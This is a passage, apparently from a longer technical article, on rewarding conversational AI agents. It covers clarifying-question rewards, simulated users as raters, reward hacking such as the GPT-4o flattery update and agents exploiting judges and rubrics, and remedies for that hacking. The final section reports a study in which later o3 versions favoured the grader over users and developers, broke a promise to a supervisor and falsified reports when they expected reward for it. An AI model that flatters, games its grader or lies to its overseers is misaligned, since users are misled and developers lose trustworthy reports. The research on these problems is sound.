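Better evidence comes from 201 crowd workers, who each wrote a document with one of the three models over at least eight turns. Workers who used the trained model were 17.6% more satisfied and spent 10.4% less time than those who used the untrained one. One participant complained that the untrained model "just agreed with me on pretty much everything", and another that the model instructed to ask questions kept repeating them. The trained model had a milder form of the same fault, since one user had to repeat information. It also asked for clarification too often on a separate test of short questions. It did so on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16%, but also on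 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%.

To compute the task result in the formula, a program needs a target to compare the draft with, such as the original article or the correct solution. The man's letter to his daughter has no correct version, so the reward in his case would depend on length and a language model's rating.

### A reward for asking questions

Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, created a target by hiding part of what a user had said. They collected detailed requests to a commercial assistant, listed the facts in each, such as the task, the budget and the place, and then removed some of them. A simulated user knows all the facts but reveals a removed one only when the agent asks about it.

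In one example, the user asks for "Palo Alto Japanese food" but wants restaurant recommendations near University Avenue for a business dinner, at about $120 a person and preferably with a private room.

A complete conversation earns

R = F₁ − λL

where L is the number of questions and F₁ measures how well the final answer covers the user's facts. F₁ falls if the answer leaves out a fact or adds an assumption the user never stated. To reward a single question, the researchers add two parts:

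reward = average of R over sampled continuations + α × min(new facts, cap)

The first part is the lookahead, in which L counts only the questions still to come. The second is the immediate gain. The cap stops the agent from increasing its reward without limit by packing many questions into one.

The paper gives no values for the weights, so the table uses invented ones: λ = 0.05, α = 0.05 and a cap of 2. The coverage scores are also invented.

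| | "Which area, and what budget?" | "What's the occasion?" |
|---|---|---|
| New facts | 2 | 1 |
| Immediate gain | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Coverage in three continuations | 0.80, 0.75, 0.70 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.85 |
| Further questions in each | 1 | 2 |
| Average after the cost of length | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Reward | 0.80 | **0.85** |

The first question uncovers more facts, but the agent then has enough information to suggest a restaurant and tends to stop before it learns about the business dinner. The second question leads to the private room and the budget. If α were above 0.10, the first question would score higher. A question that uncovers nothing, such as one about allergies, scores the average lookahead of the other candidates minus λ, here 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70. Training makes the agent more likely to ask questions that score above the average for that point in the conversation.

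To save computing, Zhang and colleagues prepare the questions, answers and continuations before training. A separate language model that knows the missing facts proposes the questions. Conversations that ask questions in different orders can uncover the same facts, so the method merges them and reuses their results.

The table shows what training did to Qwen3.5-27B, a language model with 27 billion parameters.

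| Request | Asked before training (%) | Asked after (%) | Coverage before | Coverage after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task unclear, details kept | 1.6 | 88.4 | 0.49 | 0.64 |
| Task unclear, many details removed | 2.0 | 91.2 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Complete | 1.6 | 5.2 | 0.58 | 0.74 |

The trained model learned to tell vague requests from complete ones. The original model was much less precise when instructed to ask when necessary, and asked clarifying questions about 43% of the complete requests. Without such an instruction, six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, asked about at most 11% of the vague requests.

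The extra questions do not explain the whole improvement. Coverage rose by 0.16 on complete requests, where the model rarely asked anything, and by 0.15 on requests that lacked only a clear task. Much of that increase probably came from learning to write answers that use the stated facts. Asking seems to have mattered more on requests missing many details, where coverage rose by 0.29. Removing the lookahead from the reward lowered coverage on these requests from 0.67 to 0.60, while removing the immediate gain lowered it only to 0.66.

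Two people agreed that nearly all the vague requests needed a question, but they had seen the complete versions and so knew what was missing. Unlike some real users, the simulated user never changes its mind, never gives half an answer and never leaves because of too many questions. Zhang and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit.

How much an agent should ask depends on the task. In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained an agent that could ask a question, show a draft or submit its work. Before showing a draft, it predicted the user's reply and revised the draft if it expected a complaint. The reward was the final task score minus a small penalty for the user's effort. After training, the agent never asked questions about mathematics problems, which were fully stated, and rarely asked about code. In writing, where the user had left most of the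 content open, questions made up about a third of its actions. When the researchers pushed it to keep asking in all three areas, its task scores fell in each.

Their comparison also shows that an agent rewarded for the whole conversation may still not converse with the user. An agent trained on the same reward without the planning and revision steps submitted its first draft on every writing task, without using any feedback. Like Zhang and colleagues, Zeng and colleagues tested only with simulated users.

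### Simulated users who rate the agent

Simulated conversations usually need two models, one to play the user and another to judge the agent. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) combines the two roles. Before each message, the simulator writes an assessment of the agent's last reply, which is hidden from the agent. It contains a private thought, a judgement of whether the agent followed the instruction, a rating from 1 to 5, and a label for criticism, praise or neither, with a short summary of any feedback. The rating can serve as the agent's reward.

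Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote these assessments, not real users. The researchers gave it conversations from WildChat, including the message the user sent after each reply, and asked it to infer what the user had been thinking. Of the 238,636 assessments it wrote, 85% were neutral, 14% critical and 1% positive. The researchers then trained simulators to write the assessment and the user's next message from the earlier conversation alone.

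On new conversations, the researchers compared the simulators' ratings with those Gemini had inferred after seeing the user's next message. They also checked the simulators against real users' ratings of 909 conversations about mathematics tutoring and document writing. The table shows rank correlations. The last column is for ordinary language models of the same size instructed to play a user.

| Simulator size (billion parameters) | With Gemini's ratings | With human ratings | Untrained simulator, with human ratings |
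|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.24 |
| 12 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 27 | 0.45 | 0.38 | 0.34 |

Training clearly helped the two smaller simulators predict human ratings, but the difference for the largest could be due to chance. Larger trained simulators came closer to Gemini's ratings but not to people's. The extra capacity may have gone into imitating Gemini, though this comparison is rough because the two tests cover different tasks.

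Naous and colleagues used the 4-billion-parameter simulator to train a small assistant in three-turn conversations. Using the simulator's own ratings as the reward took 2.45 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, 55% fewer than the 5.48 × 10¹⁹ needed when a separate 14-billion-parameter model was the judge. This comparison leaves out the computing used to produce Gemini's assessments. The two assistants met 41.4% and 41.1% of the requirements in a test of real requests, up from 28.8% before training. But an assistant trained on an untrained simulator's ratings scored 40.5% with even less computing, so the more accurate ratings made little difference here.

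The reward in this experiment was the average rating over the turns. Averaging removes the advantage of longer chats, but the reward is still based on ratings of single replies. If the simulated user gives a clarifying question a 2 and the answer that follows a 5, the question lowers the average even if it made the answer possible.

#### Ratings that users never gave

A simulator can be right about an opinion the user never expressed. A user who rephrases a request without complaining was probably dissatisfied with the first answer, and Gemini could infer this from the rephrased request. The inference is weaker when the user changes the subject, and there is none for the last reply in a conversation, because no message follows it. Simulators trained on these assessments therefore get no direct evidence of whether users were satisfied when they left.

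Gemini's instructions also limited it to things a user could easily notice, such as format, length and whether the reply covered every part of the request. That is realistic for a user's immediate reaction, but if the man sends the letter and it upsets his daughter, his reaction to the draft would not have predicted her response. The check against human ratings doesn't cover such cases. Even on tutoring and document writing, a correlation of 0.4 accounts for only about 16% of the variation in how people ranked the conversations.

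A simulator's behaviour can also decide the reward whatever the agent does. *MIMESIS* (2026) describes a persuasion experiment in which Claude Opus 5 was meant to play the user but refused on all 672 turns. The reward measured how far the simulated user changed its opinion, so every agent scored zero. Other faults are harder to catch. Naous and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter simulator complained on only 55% of the turns where the real user had complained. An agent may also learn a simulator's habits, and in *LOGIGEN* (2026) this raised the reward while the agent got worse at its task.

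Simulators can also be unreliable with new agents, because they learn from people's reactions to older ones. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) trains a simulator on conversations with nine shopping agents and tests it with four others. Naous and colleagues cite this work as evidence that simulators are more reliable with unfamiliar agents when they write hidden thoughts.

*Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj et al., 2026) proposes judging a user simulator by how well assistants trained with it serve real people. The paper compares language models instructed to play a user with one trained on real users' messages from WildChat. Assistants trained with the role-playing models did worse, and giving those models detailed personas narrowed the gap but did not close it. A larger model helped only the simulator trained on real messages.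 The same test could show whether a simulator's unspoken ratings are useful, but real users would have to say what they thought of the assistant trained with them.

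## What goes wrong when the agent is trained on the prediction

A predictor that scores almost every reply correctly can still make an agent much worse, because training makes high-scoring replies more common even when their scores are wrong. Suppose the lonely man writes that he might phone his former colleague, but they haven't spoken for three years. The untrained agent gives one of four kinds of reply. The predictor scores three of them correctly but greatly overrates flattery, which the agent gives only 1% of the time. The figures in the table are invented. The last four columns show how often the agent gives each reply, and a smaller β means training pushes harder for predicted reward.

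| Reply | True quality | Predicted reward | Before training | β = 2 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a way to start the call | 3 | 3 | 50% | 62% | 45% | 2% |
| Offers general encouragement | 2 | 2 | 40% | 30% | 5% | 0% |
| Changes the subject | 1 | 1 | 9% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Says the colleague must miss him terribly | 0 | 5 | 1% | 3% | 50% | 98% |
| **Average true quality** | | | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 0.1 |
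| **Average predicted reward** | | | 2.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

Light training improves the agent, because the helpful suggestion gains more than the flattery. With harder training, the flattery dominates and quality collapses, while the predicted reward keeps rising. An accuracy test would give little warning, because only about one in fifty random pairs of ordinary replies would include the flattering reply, so the predictor would look almost perfect. The same thing happened to Meta's agent when it learned to say "bye".

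The percentages come from the usual training objective, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives as maximising

average predicted reward − β × KL

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the agent has drifted from its starting model. It is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the agent's replies. The best solution makes each reply's new probability proportional to its old probability times e^(reward / β). At β = 0.5, the flattering reply is about 50 times as common as before, which subtracts 0.5 × log 50 = 2.0 from its 5 points. This leaves about 3 points, the same as the helpful suggestion, so the two end up almost equally common.

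*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, calls it "optimization amplification" when strong training turns small flaws in a predictor into systematic exploitation. Quality also falls with real predictors. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton found that training on a reward model beyond a certain point lowered the score from a more trusted reward model.

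### The GPT-4o update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that OpenAI trains its models on several rewards, for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding flattery in check, and that the ratings probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

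An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can do this together. Suppose the main reward gives a frank reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.6, while the ratings reward gives them 0.3 and 0.9. If the ratings make up a share w of the total, the frank reply leads by

0.4 × (1 − w) − 0.6 × w = 0.4 − w

Raising w from 0 to 0.25 leaves the frank reply ahead, but a second increase of the same size, to 0.5, puts the flattering reply ahead. OpenAI similarly reports that each of its changes had looked beneficial on its own. It presents this explanation as an early assessment, so it is unclear how much of the flattery came from the ratings.

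OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Its fixed test sets gave generally good results, but none of the ones used to approve releases measured flattery. A small live test also went well. OpenAI judges such tests by users' ratings, their choices between replies and how much they use the product, so this one partly measured what the new reward had trained the model to increase. A reply that earned a thumbs-up by flattering the user would have counted as a success in both training and the live test.

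Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about its tone and style than about flattery. OpenAI released it anyway because users in the live test had liked it, and later called that decision wrong. By Sunday, April 27, the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about a day later.

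OpenAI said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later added tests for flattery to its release process and promised to block releases over behaviour problems, even when live tests looked good. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI then scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as part of the reward in training. On a fixed set of messages, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model. In early live tests, flattering replies became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying ones. The live figures are preliminary but good evidence of a real improvement. But a sycophancy score is also a prediction, and an agent could lower it by disagreeing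 with users who are right.

### "Okay" and "galactic"

OpenAI's account doesn't show how the model changed step by step during training. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) recorded these changes for two open-ended tasks in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. In one, an agent wrote a counsellor's next reply in a conversation with a patient, and the reward came from a predictor trained on clinical psychologists' preferences. In the other, an agent wrote short stories, and the predictor was trained on people's preferences between stories. Both agents started from the same 35-billion-parameter language model, but the counselling agent's version had received extra clinical training.

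The researchers trained each agent for 200 steps and tested it during training on a benchmark not used in the reward. For counselling they used MindEval, in which one language model plays 50 patients and another rates the conversations from 1 to 6. For stories they used EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which is scored from 0 to 100. In both tasks, the predicted reward kept rising, but the benchmark score rose and then fell.

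By the end of training, about 60% of the counselling replies opened with "Okay", up from almost none. Almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. A single "Okay" does no harm. The predictor saw only one new reply at a time, so it could not penalise an opening for being common across conversations. The habits also made individual replies worse. When a patient mentioned meeting his wife after her dental appointment and having ice cream with her, the agent asked what she had been like "on that first date".

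The agent's private reasoning changed too, though the predictor never scored it. In the story task, the share of reasoning passages that named the prompts' source, an online forum, rose from 1% to 59%.

#### Penalties that change during training

Baldo and colleagues tried to stop these habits as they appeared. Every five steps, a large language model read 32 recent replies, along with their scores, and looked for bad habits in the ones that training was about to reinforce. It could add one penalty at a time to a list, such as a penalty for asking several questions at once. A smaller model then checked every new reply against the list, and the reward became

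reward = predicted reward − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

Suppose one reply has a predicted reward of 1.4 but opens with filler and asks three questions, which triggers two penalties totaling 1.0. Its reward is 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4, so a plainer reply with a predicted reward of 0.9 and no penalties scores higher. The method removes a penalty from the list once none of the sampled replies trigger it.

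The table compares training with and without penalties. The last column gives the average predicted reward late in training, before any penalties.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Benchmark score at step 200 | Predicted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counselling, predictor alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 1.00 |
| Counselling, with penalties | **3.92** | **3.80** | 0.92 |
| Stories, predictor alone | 58.9 | 54.8 | 12.19 |
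| Stories, with penalties | **62.1** | **60.5** | 10.93 |

With penalties, the agents scored higher on the benchmarks despite earning less predicted reward. Their scores still fell after peaking, but by less than half as much as without them. Some of that drop may be chance, since the highest of many noisy scores is usually inflated by luck.

The benefit for counselling was largely stylistic. MindEval averages five ratings, and about half of the improvement late in training came from the rating for natural, unformulaic language, which rose from 2.52 to 3.66. The rating for clinical accuracy and competence rose only from 3.54 to 3.73. The model that wrote the penalties also rated the benchmark conversations, but ratings of the same conversations by two other language models showed similar or larger improvements. No psychologists judged the trained agents' conversations, so it is unknown whether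 they would prefer the agent trained with penalties.

#### Two fixes that did not work

A predictor might detect a habit if its input showed the agent repeating it. Baldo and colleagues therefore trained the counselling agent on conversations with a simulated patient, in which the agent wrote up to four replies. The predictor scored each reply given the earlier ones, and the reward was the average score. The benchmark score again rose and then fell as the predicted reward climbed. Some of the agent's habits were the same as before, including asking several questions at once.

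The researchers also tried to correct the predictor by adding about 15,000 preference pairs to its original 30,000 and retraining it. In each new pair, the preferred reply had a high predicted reward and triggered no penalties, while the other triggered at least one. The retrained predictor was about as accurate as the original on the ordinary test set (78.61% compared with 78.48%). When they trained a new agent on it, the benchmark score fell as before, but most of the bad habits were new. Similarly, in the phone call example, correcting the score for flattery would leave the agent to find another reply that the predictor overrates. Adding penalties during training improved the results in both experiments.

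### Do rubrics escape the problem?

A rubric shows a developer what the agent is rewarded for, but the agent can still exploit the judge's mistakes or gaps in the criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* by training agents on medical and scientific questions.

To measure the judge's mistakes, they compared its verdicts with those of three stronger language models. At regular intervals, they calculated how much of the agent's credit on newly credited criteria all three stronger models rejected. With a cheap judge, GPT-4o mini, the rejected share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a better and much more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28% and did not grow.

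The judges made three kinds of mistakes, about equally often. They gave credit when a reply met only part of a criterion, implied something it had to state, or was on the right topic but missed the exact point. If a rubric for the lonely man required both an opening line for the call and a good time to ring, a judge might give full credit for the opening line alone. The better judge made the same kinds of mistakes, but only about a seventh as many.

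Even the better judge could not make up for gaps in the rubric. After the researchers trained an agent with that judge on medical questions, the three stronger models preferred the trained agent's answers on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows how the trained agent's ratings differed from the original model's on a seven-point scale when the rubric was not used.

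| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The rubrics rewarded adding material. Criteria that required something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria for checking facts or leaving something out carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could mislead. During training, answers grew longer and contained more claims, including more false ones. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether rebalancing the weights would help, so the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational. The stronger models could also share a bias towards short answers.

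Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), also at Scale AI, tried to make rubrics harder to exploit. In *Rubric Dropout*, they removed a random selection of criteria from each rubric at every training step. For example, an agent that learns to open every answer with a tidy summary earns nothing for it when the criterion about organisation is missing. The same shortened rubric applies to all the replies to a prompt, so their scores remain comparable.

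The researchers tested the agents on questions not used in training, and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the answers. The table gives the judge's scores in per cent for the largest model they trained. "Late" is the average over the last third of training.

| Criteria removed at each step | Medical, best | Medical, late | Science, best | Science, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
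| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | **31.5** | **30.1** | **69.8** | **57.4** |

Dropping criteria hardly changed the best scores, but it slowed the later decline without stopping it. On scientific questions, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria removed. In the medical run with the full rubric, the training judge's score climbed to 72% while the stronger judge's score for the same test answers fell. Removing 60% of the criteria gave slightly worse late results than removing none, probably because too little of each rubric remained.

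Random removal works less well when several criteria measure nearly the same thing. If three criteria reward good organisation and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time (0.5³). Yang and colleagues therefore also removed similar criteria as a group, which improved the results further. Dropout needs no extra calls to the judge, so it adds little computation for anyone already using rubrics. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubrics before training starts, and developers could combine the two methods.

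### What the remedies cost

The other remedies apply to any predicted reward, but each has a cost.

| Remedy | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Limit drift from the starting model | Holds back real improvement too | No one knows the right limit in advance |
| Mix several rewards | More models to train and run | Predictors may share a flaw |
| Add penalties during training | A judge must check every reply | A habit must appear before anyone can penalise it |
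| Stop early | Gives up any later improvement | Choosing when to stop requires a trustworthy measure |

#### Limiting drift

A developer limits drift by raising β in the training objective. In the phone call example, β = 2 keeps flattery at 3% but also leaves the agent offering general encouragement 30% of the time. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how a tight limit keeps the agent close to a starting model that may not be good enough, while a loose one lets the agent exploit the reward.

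The limit can do harm when training would otherwise improve the agent. In a reward hacking test in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), ordinary training reduced the hacking, but raising β to 0.3 removed this benefit and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained agents with judges that had learned from a larger language model's verdicts. When the judges gave scores without reasoning first, every agent eventually scored well with its own judge and badly with the larger model. Neither a penalty on drift nor a rubric for the judge prevented this hacking, and a bigger judge only delayed it.

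Developers can also relax the limit in stages, by periodically making the current agent the new starting model. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) found that this led to clearly higher true reward than a single stage, even at similar levels of predicted reward. In theory, the two approaches should give the same result. Each stage multiplies a reply's probability by e^(reward / β), so four stages at β = 2 should match one at β = 0.5, and both would end with 50% flattery in the example. The paper attributes the difference to the path that training takes, which the formula ignores.

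#### Mixing rewards

Adding a second predictor helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose the second agrees with the first about the three ordinary replies to the man but gives the flattering reply 0. Averaging the two predictions lowers the flattering reply's score from 5 to 2.5, below the helpful suggestion's 3. If the second predictor also gives the flattering reply 5, the average is still 5. Predictors trained on similar data may well share such mistakes. Yang and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Jacob Eisenstein and others, which found that combining reward models reduces reward hacking but does not eliminate it.

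The GPT-4o update shows that adding a reward for a *different* quality can make the combined reward worse. This can happen even if the new reward contains useful information, because it reduces the influence of the existing rewards. OpenAI still regards users' ratings as useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

#### Adding penalties

Baldo and colleagues' penalties target habits that the agent has already developed, so no one has to foresee them. The large model that writes the penalties runs in the background, but the smaller judge must check every reply, which takes extra computing. The method also acts late, since "okay" spread as fast as it had without penalties until a penalty for it entered the list. A wrong penalty could suppress something useful. For example, one penalty covered turning to the future when the patient had been talking about the present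 or recent past, which a counsellor may sometimes have good reason to do.

#### Stopping early

Stopping training early is the easiest remedy if the developer knows when to stop. In the counselling experiment, the agent trained on the predictor alone scored 3.69 at its best and averaged 3.39 late in training, while the agent trained with penalties averaged 3.84. Stopping at the best point would have achieved two thirds of the improvement that the penalties produced. But the researchers could identify that point only from the benchmark, because the predicted reward was still rising there.

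Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that doesn't require a stronger judge. They had the agent write answers with the rubric, then compared how probable the agent found those answers with and without it. When the two probabilities are close, the agent already writes much as it would with the rubric. In training with the weaker judge, this measure stopped improving at about the same time as the stronger models' scores, within 100 training steps, while the weaker judge's own score kept rising almost to the end. The method needs a rubric and has worked only in these medical and scientific experiments.

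*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to test such warning signals. The researchers planted known biases in a judge so they could identify when an agent began to exploit those biases. They then tested whether another agent could find that moment from the training records.

An outside judge can also be wrong. When Liu and colleagues trained agents with judges that reasoned before scoring, the agents scored well even with the larger model. When the researchers read the replies, they found that one agent had learned to exploit the larger model's weaknesses instead of answering well. The same agent beat its fixed competitor about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, which a different language model judged, so a developer who watched only these scores would have seen no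 reason to stop training.

### Siding with the grader

An agent can start its replies with "Okay" without having learned anything about the predictor that rewards them. A more general strategy is to work out what the grader (the process that scores the agent) rewards, and then do that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect because, when the grader rewards what the developer intended, a reward-seeking agent behaves the same way as one that follows the developer's intentions.

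The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore put the two in conflict. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from four stages of a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of code and users preferred another. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. The measure is

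gap = share using the style when the grader prefers it − share using it when users prefer it

If 80% of the first copy's programs use the style and 30% of the second's do, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The researchers repeated the comparison with OpenAI's leadership, representing the developer, in place of users. For their main results, they converted the shares to log-odds so that shares near 0% or 100% could be compared fairly with the rest.

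Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the later versions favored the grader over both users and developers more than the earlier ones did. The gap between users and developers changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that the later versions had simply become better at learning from documents, since that should have widened all the gaps. The trend was clear on short programming problems but weaker and mixed on some other sets, including one of realistic coding exercises.

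Another test examined honesty instead of code style. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, but it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Documents said the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 |
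| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 |

In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The late version was very honest when it had learned that honesty was rewarded, and usually dishonest when it had learned that dishonesty was. A second test, in which the model could falsify a report, gave a similar result.

This makes it harder to fix reward hacking by improving the reward. A better grader would catch more bad behaviour, but a reward-seeking model that correctly predicts what the grader will reward still gets full reward, so training does not discourage its strategy. The model may then behave differently wherever it predicts that grading will be weaker or absent. Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, which often contain clear clues about how the work will be scored. Højmark and colleagues think the falsified reports suggest the trend may extend beyond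 coding, but they limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested. They suggest that in ordinary chat the same model might rely on simpler rules for satisfying users.
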